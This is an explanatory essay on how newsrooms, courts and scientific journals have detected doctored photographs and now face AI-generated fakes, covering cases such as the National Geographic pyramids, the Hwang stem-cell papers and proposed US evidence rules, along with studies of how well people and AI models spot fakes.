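The first digital editing systems cost between $300,000 and $2 million, according to Lasica's *Photographs that lie*, and publishers bought them to save money on production. In February 1982 *National Geographic* digitally moved two pyramids closer together to fit a horizontal photograph of a camel train at Giza onto its vertical cover. Gordon Gahan, who had taken the picture, complained when he saw the cover. Wilbur Garrett, the editor, defended the change as a new point of view, as if the photographer had moved "a few feet to one side", in the words of a 1984 article summarising his argument, quoted by the Bronx Documentary Center.

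Garrett's defence also explains why readers had little to go on. The gap between two distant pyramids does change as a person walks, so nothing on the cover looked impossible. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids* suggests that nobody might have noticed if Gahan had kept quiet. He could recognise the change because he remembered taking the picture. In 2016 National Geographic called the resulting outcry "deserved" and said it had learned its lesson.

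In March 2003, *Los Angeles Times* staff photographer Brian Walski photographed a British soldier gesturing at a crowd of civilians near Basra during the invasion of Iraq. He combined two frames taken moments apart to pair the better view of the soldier with the better view of the crowd. The *Times* put the composite on its front page, and other papers used it too. An employee at one of them, the *Hartford Courant*, noticed that some of the civilians in the background appeared twice. The photography editor there, who had missed this, enlarged the file to about six times its size, saw the duplication and telephoned Los Angeles. Walski admitted what he had done. The *Times* dismissed him and printed the composite with both originals, explaining that its policy forbade altering the content of news photographs.

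In August 2006 Reuters distributed a picture by Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, of smoke rising over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Charles Johnson, who ran the conservative blog Little Green Footballs, pointed out that the same puffs of smoke repeated in a regular pattern. Someone had used the cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture onto another, to make the smoke thicker and darker. Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks in bad light. Reuters withdrew the picture and ended its relationship with him. Bloggers then found a second picture, altered to show an Israeli jet dropping three flares instead of one. Reuters removed all 920 of Hajj's pictures from its archive and ordered a senior editor to review every photograph from the conflict before release.

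In the 2008 case, the fabricated picture came from outside the press. On 9 July the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a picture of four missiles taking off together. The French news agency AFP distributed it, and several large newspapers put it on their front pages. The next day the Associated Press sent out a nearly identical picture from the same source with only three missiles in the air. *The New York Times*, whose own website had used the first version, compared the two on its news blog and marked where smoke and dust in one part of the picture matched another part. AFP retracted the picture but had no photographer to dismiss, because the person who had added the missile worked for the Iranian military.

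In the 2003 and 2006 cases, people spotted the alterations by eye. The duplicated civilians and the repeating smoke were visible in the published pictures, so the people who noticed them did not need an original. Unlike a newspaper reader, they had a digital file they could enlarge, some familiarity with editing software, and a reason to keep looking. Johnson distrusted press coverage of Israel's war and had already helped to discredit a set of documents used by CBS News. They also relied on mistakes that more careful photo editing would have avoided. Professional picture staff at the *Hartford Courant*, Reuters and AFP had approved the pictures.

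### The controls newsrooms use

Written rules came first, and they have become more specific as software has made more kinds of editing possible. Reuters forbids adding or deleting anything in the subject of a photograph, as well as excessive lightening, darkening, blurring or colour changes. The Associated Press allows cropping, dust removal and minor adjustments of tone, but forbids changes to content. *National Geographic* makes only similar repairs, such as removing a scratch from a scanned negative, according to Marketplace (2016). Moving a pyramid slightly would break these rules even if it misled nobody, so an editor doesn't have to argue with a photographer on deadline about whether an edit is misleading.

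Editors then need a way to check whether photographers have followed the rules. *National Geographic* requires raw files from everyone, including photographers it trusts and stock agencies. Its director of photography, Sarah Leen, told DigitalRev (2016) that "you can't always tell if a photo is fake", at least without a lot of forensic work. If there is no raw file, the editors question the photographer in detail about the picture, and sometimes reject it because of the answers. Reuters, by contrast, told its freelances in 2015 to stop sending pictures processed from raw files and to send the JPEG saved by the camera, which leaves less room for editing and reaches the desk faster. A news agency has minutes to compare two versions of a picture, rather than the weeks the magazine has.

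The punishment for breaking the rules can be out of proportion to the change. Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had shared a Pulitzer Prize for the Associated Press's coverage of Syria, removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. He told his editors in January 2014. The agency checked almost 500 of his pictures and found no other alteration, but it still stopped working with him and withdrew all his pictures from its commercial archive. The missing camera had no bearing on what the picture reported. But the agency's customers relied on not having to check its pictures one by one, and they could not do so if it tolerated small lies.

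Photography contests test compliance better than newspapers do, because they examine the files of every entrant who advances far enough. Disqualifications almost tripled in the 2015 World Press Photo contest, according to The Intercept (2015), and the organization then published a detailed code of what counts as manipulation. The disqualification rate fell only from 20% to 16% the next year, Tucher notes, though many of these entrants were professionals who had worked for years under rules against altering pictures. The figures include careless processing as well as deception, and contest entries may be more heavily processed than daily news pictures, so the figures can't be applied to newspapers, but they do suggest that compliance is weak when nobody checks.

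None of this helps with footage from people who have never agreed to the rules. The BBC set up a desk for material from its audience in 2005, the year in which passengers' phones recorded the bombing of the London Underground, and other large news organisations built similar teams. In 2023 the BBC launched BBC Verify, which also shows viewers how it does the checking. These teams look at three things:

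- **Source.** They search for the earliest copy of the clip, which often turns out to be years old and from another country. They examine the account that posted it, contact the person, and ask for the original file and anything else filmed at the same time.
- **Place.** They match buildings, road signs and hills in the footage with satellite images and street-level photographs.
- **Time.** They compare the shadows with the position of the sun, the sky with weather records, and the events with other people's footage.

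These checks involve a lot of looking, but they aren't perceptual detection, because the checker compares the clip with records that its maker did not supply. A journalist who can't tell whether an explosion is real can still find out that the street is in a different city from the one claimed. The checks are slow, and a team can do them for only a small share of what people post.

### Whether viewers trust the picture or the people behind it

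Philosophers have argued about what this history means for AI-generated video. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know about public events from others' accounts. Recordings keep the people giving these accounts honest, a role Rini calls an epistemic backstop, or a last line of support for knowledge. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie, as when a tape of Richard Nixon ordering the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry ended his denials in 1974. More often, recordings discourage lies in advance, because people who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it.

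Rini argues that recordings can settle disputes between witnesses because viewers need not trust whoever made them. She compares a painting of Looty, Queen Victoria's dog, with a photograph of the dog. Someone who learns about Looty from the painting relies on the painter's skill and honesty, as they would on a witness, while the photograph gives them something closer to seeing the dog. Once convincing deepfakes are common, viewers will have to ask who made a video and whether to believe that person. Video would then be just more testimony and could no longer settle such disputes. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings, and that public figures, knowing this, will feel freer to lie.

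Photoshop did not cause a collapse of this kind, and she takes that objection seriously. She replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, that software can produce fakes in bulk, and that a faker who is challenged can quickly make a second video to support the first. She also thinks that video has been backing up photographs all along. She concedes that still pictures may already have sunk to the level of testimony without much harm, because people could ask to see the video.

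The press scandals do not fit that last reply very well. Still pictures, enlarged files and a confession settled them, without any video. Press photographers also built their reputation in the early 20th century, when few news events were on film, so something other than film was supporting their pictures.

Don Fallis, another philosopher, describes the damage as a matter of degree. According to Cavedon-Taylor's summary in *Deepfakes*, Fallis holds that a video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not, and that a bigger difference means more information. If, to use invented numbers, a video of a politician taking a bribe would turn up in 50 of every 100 cases in which he took one and in 1 of every 100 in which he did not, a viewer who had put the chance of his guilt at 10% should raise it to about 85% after seeing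 the video. If cheap fakes increase the 1 to 5, the video is still evidence, but much weaker, and the same viewer should get only to about 53%. Fallis compares this with the stripes of the venomous coral snake, which become less informative as harmless snakes with similar stripes become more common.

This framing fits the record, partly because it allows the chance that a picture is false to vary by channel. The same picture is less likely to be false if it comes from an agency that demands photographers' files and dismisses those who cheat than if it comes from an unknown account. The framing also allows for fakes that mislead only a little. Walski's soldier and civilians really were at that spot, and his composite misrepresented only a single instant. The weakness is that, apart from a few contest results, there is no good estimate of how many published news pictures were fakes, before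 AI or since.

Habgood-Coote argues that viewers never relied on the picture alone. He builds on Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of photography, who argued that digital editing did not destroy trust in photographs because, in the settings where people use them as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished". Habgood-Coote also draws on Sanford Goldberg's idea of diffuse reliance. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers to do their jobs properly, without relying on anyone in particular. If recordings work in the same way, deepfakes mean that more people are breaking the rules of a practice in which some people always did, which is bad but does not change the kind of trust people place in video.

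Reuters' treatment of Hajj supports him. Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that a photograph keeps its value as a document even if the photographer is not offering it as a true record. That seems right when the shutter opens, since the camera records whatever is there. But a reader sees a file that has since passed through several hands. After finding two altered pictures, Reuters withdrew 920 because it no longer trusted Hajj. Rini, explaining a philosopher she partly follows, includes the condition that somebody made and reproduced the photograph "according to standard photographic norms". That condition means viewers were depending on people from the start, whether or not they noticed.

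Habgood-Coote's history is less secure. The Cardiff University essay presents the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s as the best model of a world full of convincing fakes, and says that trust in photography survived. But daily newspapers then printed very few photographs, so readers had little trust in news photographs to lose. Some of his best evidence, including the 1898 remark that "everybody fakes" and Parkinson's speech, came from people discussing photography in general, at a time when the usual offence was flattering retouching. The episode shows how a trade earned trust in a new product, but it is weaker evidence on whether trust can survive many convincing fakes. In 2023 Habgood-Coote also thought that most deepfakes were too crude to fool anybody. That view has dated badly, since a generated picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster has stopped trains.

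Professional punishment deters only people who want to stay in the trade. An anonymous poster has no job to lose and no archive for an agency to withdraw, and can easily open another account. This objection doesn't undermine Lopes's claim, because he was writing only about settings with professional norms, but it does have force against Habgood-Coote, who extends the claim to video in general. He answers that online communities can do their own policing. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to call out Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. It is a good example of people exposing fakes without an institution behind them. But they knew the community that the impostors were imitating, and most people who come across a clip of a distant war don't have that kind of familiarity with what it shows.

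Verification desks offer a partial answer, since a broadcaster that checks an anonymous clip risks its own reputation on the result. But one of Rini's points is stronger here than the history suggests. The desks ask for more footage from the same phone and look for other people's videos of the same event, and both checks rely on the assumption that a faker can't easily produce them. World Press Photo makes the same assumption when it asks for the frames taken before and after an entry. If software can generate a matching set on demand, these checks will become less reliable, and verifiers will have to depend more on evidence outside a faker's control, such as satellite images and eyewitnesses whom a reporter can find.

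The desks also can't help viewers who see a clip before anyone has checked it. In November 2014 millions of people watched a YouTube video in which a Syrian boy seemed to run through gunfire to rescue a girl. Several news outlets published it. A few days later a Norwegian director, Lars Klevberg, told the BBC that he had shot it in Malta with actors and that his team had posted it as though it were real.

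## How courts test photographs

Jurors, unlike people scrolling through videos online, see a photograph only after someone has vouched for it and a judge has admitted it. The other side can then challenge it before the jurors decide how much weight to give it. American courts adopted this procedure in the late 19th century, after judges had disagreed about what kind of evidence a photograph was.

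### Witness or illustration

In *Franklin v. State*, an 1882 Georgia murder case, the judge defended showing the jury a photograph of a wound. "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun," he wrote, reasoning that sunlight had made the picture and that a picture was more accurate than a witness's memory.

On the rival view, a photograph only illustrates what a human witness says, because somebody chose the lens, the angle and the moment, and somebody could have retouched the negative. The legal historian Jennifer Mnookin traces the dispute in *The Image of Truth* (1998). By her account, judges settled it by classing photographs with the maps, models and diagrams that witnesses already used to explain their testimony. A photograph then counted only as part of the testimony of a witness who swore it was accurate. Mnookin also points out that this was partly a fiction,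 since jurors tend to treat a picture of a wound as proof.

The analogy was still useful because lawyers could cross-examine the person vouching for a photograph. Courts therefore did not have to decide how good jurors were at spotting fakes.

### From the witness to the perjury charge

The party that wants to use a photograph first calls a witness. Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence* explains that the witness can be the photographer or anyone else who knows what the picture shows. A neighbour who has never touched the camera can vouch for a picture of a street. The judge also asks whether the picture is relevant, and can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Lawyers often argue about this when prosecutors offer graphic pictures of wounds.

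The other side's lawyer can then ask the witness how well they know the place and when they last saw it, offer other photographs, or argue that somebody altered the file. If the judge admits the picture anyway, the lawyer can still try to persuade the jury not to believe it.

Either side may call experts, but their methods have error rates and their evidence must be submitted on time. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a federal case in New York, the parties disputed whether recordings were AI-generated or manipulated. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, the court rejected the expert report because it came too late, and the court never decided the question.

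Finally, a witness who knowingly vouches for a fake commits perjury, and a person who submits fabricated evidence risks prosecution for obstruction of justice. These penalties apply even to people a news agency cannot punish, because witnesses must appear under their own names and can be prosecuted whether or not they have a career in photography to lose. The penalties do not prevent honest mistakes, and the clients who identified their dead relatives at William Mumler's 1869 hearing were probably sincere.

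### Cameras that nobody was watching

No witness has seen what an X-ray shows or what a security camera records in an empty building, so nobody can swear that the picture matches their memory. Under what lawyers call the silent witness theory, courts accept evidence that a reliable process made the picture in place of an eyewitness, and the picture counts as proof in its own right.

In *United States v. Taylor*, a federal appeal decided in 1976, robbers had locked the bank's staff in the vault before the camera took the pictures at issue. Witnesses who had not seen the robbery testified about how the film was loaded, how the camera was triggered, who removed the film and who had it until it was developed. The court held that this testimony was enough to admit the photographs. In effect, it accepted a provenance record given orally by people whom the defence could question.

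The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and which many states copy, include this route as Rule 901(b)(9). It covers evidence showing that a process or system "produces an accurate result".

### How little Rule 901 requires

Rule 901(a), the general standard for authentication, requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what they claim. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. A judge who thinks a video is probably fake must still let the jury see it if reasonable people could disagree, unless another rule excludes it.

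State courts apply similar rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case about a video of a man sexually abusing a woman. Police never found the device that recorded it, so nobody could describe a reliable process, and the woman had been asleep during the abuse. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to authenticate the video. The defence lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

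The decision protects victims from the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises similar guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it. But a witness's recognition of a person or place is weaker evidence than it used to be, because somebody with photographs of a person and a room can now generate a video of both. US federal courts have not settled how to deal with this. In one Virginia case, a federal court held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

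### Testing people on evidence photographs

A low threshold makes sense if jurors can tell real from fake in what the judge admits. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog reproduces their summary in *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training did not help. They were at chance on images and audio, where they too readily accepted fakes, and below chance on video and text, where they too readily dismissed genuine items.

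Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kind of photograph people submit in everyday disputes. They collected 200 genuine pictures, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts, and left out anything that looked professionally staged. An AI model described each picture in detail, and six image generators each made a new picture from the description. This produced 1,200 fakes, which the researchers did not narrow down to the best ones.

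In the study, 136 adults without forensic training each saw ten genuine and ten fake pictures. They could not zoom in, and they answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" for each picture. When they answered "real" or "synthetic", they were right 64.8% of the time. Four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 pictures.

| Pictures | People: called fake | AI models, average: called fake |
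|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus fakes | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 fakes | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image fakes | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 fakes | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max fakes | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| All fakes | 65.4% | 44.1% |

Tan and colleagues describe people's results on the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance. This is slightly too harsh, because they compare the hit rate with 50% instead of with the false alarm rate, which was 35.8%. On a test with equal numbers of real images and Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes, people would be right about 56% of the time, which is better than guessing but still a poor basis for a verdict.

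The type of evidence mattered too. People rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. With damaged electronics they erred the other way and accepted 43.1% of the fakes. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures. The fastest fifth of answers, at about 12 seconds each, were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes each, were right 60.6% of the time.

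People were sometimes right when the AI models were wrong. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four AI models confidently called it real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. People were right and most of the AI models were wrong on 18.8% of all pictures. The reverse happened on 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on 15.2%. Three specialised detectors did worse than the general models, catching at most 9.2% of the fakes.

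The two experiments gave different results on whether confidence predicts accuracy. In the photograph test, accuracy rose from about 30% among people who were nearly guessing to 82% among those who were completely certain, but Wang and his colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The difference may be partly because the photograph test included some very easy fakes, which people could be both sure and right about. The link between confidence and accuracy matters in a jury room because a confident juror can sway the others.

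Neither experiment reproduced a trial. Tan and colleagues' volunteers had no testimony or case file, knew that some of the pictures were fake, and were not judges or jurors. Newer AI models are also much better at some versions of this task, as the portrait test by Kim and colleagues showed. Still, the results show that viewers who have only the picture cannot reliably catch the fakes that a low threshold lets through.

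### The proposals for AI evidence

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying AI since 2023. Its chair, federal judge Jesse Furman, sets out two draft rules in a report to the committee above it, with minutes of the discussion attached (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

Draft Rule 707 would require acknowledged AI output presented without an expert, such as a program's opinion on how similar two works of art are, to meet the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion. The rule would not stop a deepfake, because a person who passes off a generated video as real does not admit that AI made it. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

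Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If they did so, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the people in a video would ordinarily no longer be enough because, according to the draft's explanatory note, an honest witness can mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The draft would not have changed the result in *Amyda*, where the defendant offered no evidence of fabrication.

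Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish either draft and instead to consult AI experts and trial lawyers at a symposium in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* dates the symposium to October 2026, and in late November both drafts were still under consideration. Rule 901(c) could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026, and Furman acknowledged that consulting first would add another year.

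Furman thinks that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and, when they are video or sound, hard for a jury to disregard. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the rule before the problem arrived. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, said that even the companies building AI tools had no reliable way to detect fakes. OpenAI gave courts a similar warning in October, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

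Those who want to wait before adopting a special rule for deepfakes point to a survey of all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had ever dealt with a deepfake challenge, and two-thirds of those had seen only one in 2024 and 2025. One of the cases researchers traced turned out to be about a "zoomed-in" clip. One committee member argued that forgery is old and trial judges are used to it. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department worried that a special rule would invite more deepfake claims and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. Outside the committee, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn still argues that courts have sufficient tools, according to Starling Lab's (2026) summary of a talk she gave.

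The survey is good evidence that deepfake disputes are not overwhelming federal judges. It is much weaker evidence that fakes are rare, because it counts challenges and so misses fakes that nobody challenged. More than half of the judges did not reply. Furman also suggested that the problem may appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases.

Shapiro's best objection to the first step of Rule 901(c) is that it is unclear how anyone could produce evidence that an undetectable deepfake is fake. Capra answered that a party could point to the device it came from, or to where the file sat among genuine ones. That is reasonable, but it requires access to the device. Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could pass it simply by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra thought that a judge would still have to find such a statement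 sufficient. Wang and his colleagues propose an easier first step, a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI, after which judges would routinely consider provenance, chain of custody and technical screening.

### The video in the California housing case

In 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court in California noticed something wrong with a video of a witness in a housing dispute involving the property company Cushman & Wakefield. The voice was monotone, the face was fuzzy and the same twitching movements kept repeating, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. This appears to be the first time a judge caught a deepfake that a party had submitted as authentic evidence. The court rejected the video and imposed sanctions.

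Detection by eye and ear worked in this case. An experienced judge raised the first doubt, and visible faults were a large part of the reason for the finding. But the fake was crude by later standards. The plaintiffs also represented themselves, so no lawyer who risked losing a licence had looked at the video first.

### When nobody challenges the picture

Kolakowski raised the doubt herself, but courts normally rely on the opposing party to do it. Draft Rule 901(c) also applies only after a party objects and brings evidence. This works for two well-funded companies, but a tenant or small shopkeeper may have no idea that a photograph is fake, or may face a claim worth less than an expert's fee. Few disputes over online refunds reach a judge. Tan and colleagues mention reports of shoppers who allegedly claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, while the platforms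 said they could not tell whether AI had been involved.

In criminal cases, a fake can also do harm before anyone can challenge it at trial, because the rules on authentication do not bind the grand juries that approve federal charges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to another person's indictment. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and no judge ruled on whether the recordings were authentic. The fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice, and the committee learned of it from one judge's reply to the survey.

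## How scientific journals check images

Scientific journals have depended on peer reviewers to catch fake images, much as courts depend on the opposing party to challenge them. Peer reviewers are researchers in the same field who read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor. According to Rossner's *How to Guard Against Image Fraud* (2006), editors had for centuries asked reviewers whether the data supported the authors' conclusions. When reviewers answer that question, they normally assume that a photograph of cells is the one the microscope took. Editors in effect left it to reviewers to notice when it was not, and reviewers mostly missed it. Science is a good field for measuring how often this happens, because published figures stay available and anyone can go back and count the altered ones.

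### The Hwang stem-cell papers

In February 2004 and May 2005, the journal *Science* published two papers by Woo Suk Hwang and his colleagues at Seoul National University. The 2004 paper reported the first cloning of human cells, and the 2005 paper reported 11 stem cell lines made from the cells of nine donors, according to Alzforum's *Science Retracts Stem Cell Papers, Fallout Continues*. The hope was that doctors could one day grow tissue matched to a particular patient.

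Reviewers approved both papers. Early on 5 December 2005, an anonymous writer pointed out duplicated images in a post on the message board of the Biological Research Information Centre (BRIC), a Korean website for biologists. According to Heise's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online*, a critique of the paper's DNA evidence followed two days later. Attention then turned to the 2004 paper. AsiaNews (2005) reported that two of its photographs, supposedly of cloned cells, appeared identical to pictures from a routine experiment published in another journal, *Molecules and Cells*.

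*PD Notebook*, a Korean television programme, had also investigated, following up anonymous tips and interviewing Hwang's co-workers, but BioEdge recounts that its sponsors withdrew and the network suspended it on 7 December. A university panel settled the matter on 23 December, when it announced that Hwang's team had fabricated the results for at least nine of the 11 lines, according to McCook's *Hwang faked results, says panel*. *Science* retracted both papers the next month.

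Mike Rossner, then managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, argued that a journal could have raised the doubt before publication. One row of pictures in the 2005 paper was supposed to show four different cell lines. When Rossner adjusted the range of tones in Photoshop, he found that the two middle pictures were the same (*Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, 2007). The editor-in-chief of *Science* had insisted that such checks would have found nothing. Rossner was right about the pictures, though by then he knew which paper to examine. He also conceded that he might still have published the paper if the authors had lied and called the duplication a clerical error. Checking the 2004 paper against itself would not have revealed photographs copied from another journal.

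### Screening at the *Journal of Cell Biology*

Rossner had started checking images by accident. In 2002 his journal moved to electronic submission, and one of the first manuscripts arrived with unusable PowerPoint images. He discovered alterations while reformatting them, as Tompa recounts in *Finding the false*. According to The Biologist's *Focus on*, he saw marks where someone had pasted in a section from another image. The journal decided to check every image in every manuscript it accepted.

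*The JCB 2003 progress policies and procedures* (2003) allows authors to adjust the brightness, contrast or colour balance of a whole image, but not to enhance or move one feature within it. Production staff look for signs of improper manipulation and refer any questions to the editors, who ask the authors for the original data and compare it with the figure. In most of the early cases the editors had the authors remake the figure from the original data, but a few manuscripts never appeared in the journal. If the editors find deliberate misrepresentation, they report it to the author's institution or funder.

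By January 2006, 25% of the manuscripts accepted since 2002 had contained at least one illustration that broke the rules, Rossner told *The New York Times* (UPI, *Now you see it; now you think you see it*, 2006). These manuscripts had all passed peer review. Most authors resolved the problem by supplying the original images. The journal revoked its acceptance of about 1% of papers because the manipulation distorted the interpretation of the data, according to *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), a guide from the Japanese research agency AMED.

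The screeners could see by eye that somebody had altered a figure, but they needed the originals to tell a tidied background from an invented result. If they had treated every alteration as fraud, they would have been wrong about 24 times in 25.

Other journals were slow to follow. Rossner complained in 2007 that many had copied the rules but most did not enforce them. He said *Nature* was screening one paper per issue, which he called a "Russian roulette policy". *Science* was screening routinely by then. More than a decade after his own journal started screening, he told *Chemistry World* that most journals still had no image screening programme.

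### The survey of 20,621 papers

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, checked 20,621 papers that 40 journals published from 1995 to 2014. All the papers mentioned the western blot, a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands on a pale strip. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist then at Stanford, looked through the photographic figures in every paper for images that appeared twice but were presented as different experiments. When something looked suspicious, she adjusted its colours in Preview, the picture viewer on Apple computers. Casadevall and Fang then examined it independently, and the three counted a paper only if they all agreed.

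Bik and colleagues found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those they checked. In 230 of these, the same image appeared twice, which can easily happen by mistake. In 356, one image overlapped another that someone had shifted, rotated or flipped. In the remaining 196, someone had altered the image, for example by copying a band from one part of a strip to another. The researchers could not establish intent in any single case, but they thought at least half of the 782 papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

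The rate was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which screened everything, compared with 4.3% in *PLoS One* and 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. This suggests that screening works, but journals also differ in how many images they print per paper, and authors with something to hide may avoid the strict ones.

Bik rarely flagged clean papers by mistake. Her colleagues confirmed 90.4% of the papers she picked out and dropped about 80. Even if all of those were clean, she had wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the clean papers, whereas Tan and colleagues' volunteers rejected more than a third of the genuine photographs. Nobody knows how many duplicates she missed, so 3.8% is a minimum for this kind of problem. The count also depends on what counts as duplication. An earlier survey of 120 papers in three cancer journals reported duplication in 24.2%, but it included many pictures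 that authors had legitimately shown twice. Bik and colleagues checked 427 papers from the same journals and found improper duplication in 6.8%.

Image problems may be much more common in some fields. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports them in 40% of the papers examined on one type of brain haemorrhage.

This is evidence that a trained person can find fabricated images by looking, on a scale that no court or newsroom has matched. But the task was unusually favourable. Bik had to decide whether two pictures in the same paper, often on the same page, were the same, rather than whether a picture looked real. Two separate experiments don't produce identical specks in identical places, so a match was close to proof that something was wrong, whether or not it was deliberate. Duplication also exposed the *Los Angeles Times* composite, in which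 some civilians appeared twice.

She could also take her time, and journals had the power to act on what she found. In a 2018 follow-up she co-wrote, *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*, 59 cases in a single journal led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions, and the editors took no action on the other 13. Someone who spots a suspicious photograph on social media can rarely make anyone produce the original.

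### Screening software

Checking every figure by hand is slow, so publishers looked for software to do it. Early programs worked poorly. One that a publishing-services company began selling in late 2007 detected only 10 of 22 manipulated images that people had already spotted by eye.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tried a newer program, Imagetwin, across its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. Imagetwin compares the images in an accepted manuscript with one another and with a database of published ones. An image specialist looks at each match, then lays one picture over the other in Photoshop and subtracts their colours, which turns identical areas black. Staff contact the authors only if the match passes all three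 stages.

ASM staff found problems in 410 of the 2,627 manuscripts they screened, and 248 of those were duplications. Many authors had left a placeholder image in a figure by mistake or had reused a control image without saying so. ASM revoked acceptance in six cases, when the authors could not explain the problem or supply the original data. It had employed image specialists since 2013, but they checked for splicing and uneven enhancement. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that before this screening, duplicates could not be found reliably unless a reviewer, an editor or an outsider pointed them out. Dealing with a problem took staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards.

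The duplication rate was 9.4% among the manuscripts that staff screened with Imagetwin. The article instead takes the closeness of 3.9% to Bik's 3.8% as a sign that the problem has not grown, but 3.9% is the share of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including thousands that nobody screened with the program. The higher rate doesn't show that the problem has grown, because Imagetwin also searches earlier papers, which Bik did not do, and ASM seems to have counted some reuse of control images that she would have allowed. The program's hit rate can't be worked out from the trial because there is no record of what it missed.

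Imagetwin also cannot check graphs or drawings. *Science* once denied that image checks could have caught Hwang, but it has since adopted a similar program, Proofig.

### Figures made with AI

This screening works best when a faked figure contains copied material or an edge where two pieces meet. AI image generators can produce a figure with neither. A novice can now alter a result by typing a request, although in 2006 the forensic specialist Hany Farid said that with proper screening "we can take it out of the hands of the novice," as Monroe reported in *Detecting fraud at journals*.

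Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots and the others were photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They told it, for example, to keep the background and reverse the trend in the protein. They needed 5 to 10 attempts on average and threw away the failures, which left 52 forgeries that pointed to a different result from the originals.

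Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of image well, then judged the 104 pictures without any special training. Their mean accuracy was 50.5%. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and the same share of the genuine images, so despite their expertise they did no better than guessing.

The test was small and covered only two kinds of image. It left out failed forgeries, so it does not show how often a forgery succeeds at the first try, but a dishonest researcher would discard failures too. The forgeries may even have been easier for screening software to catch than real fraud, because they were made from published figures and a program that searches earlier papers might have matched some of them. A forgery made from a researcher's own unpublished image would have no earlier figure to match.

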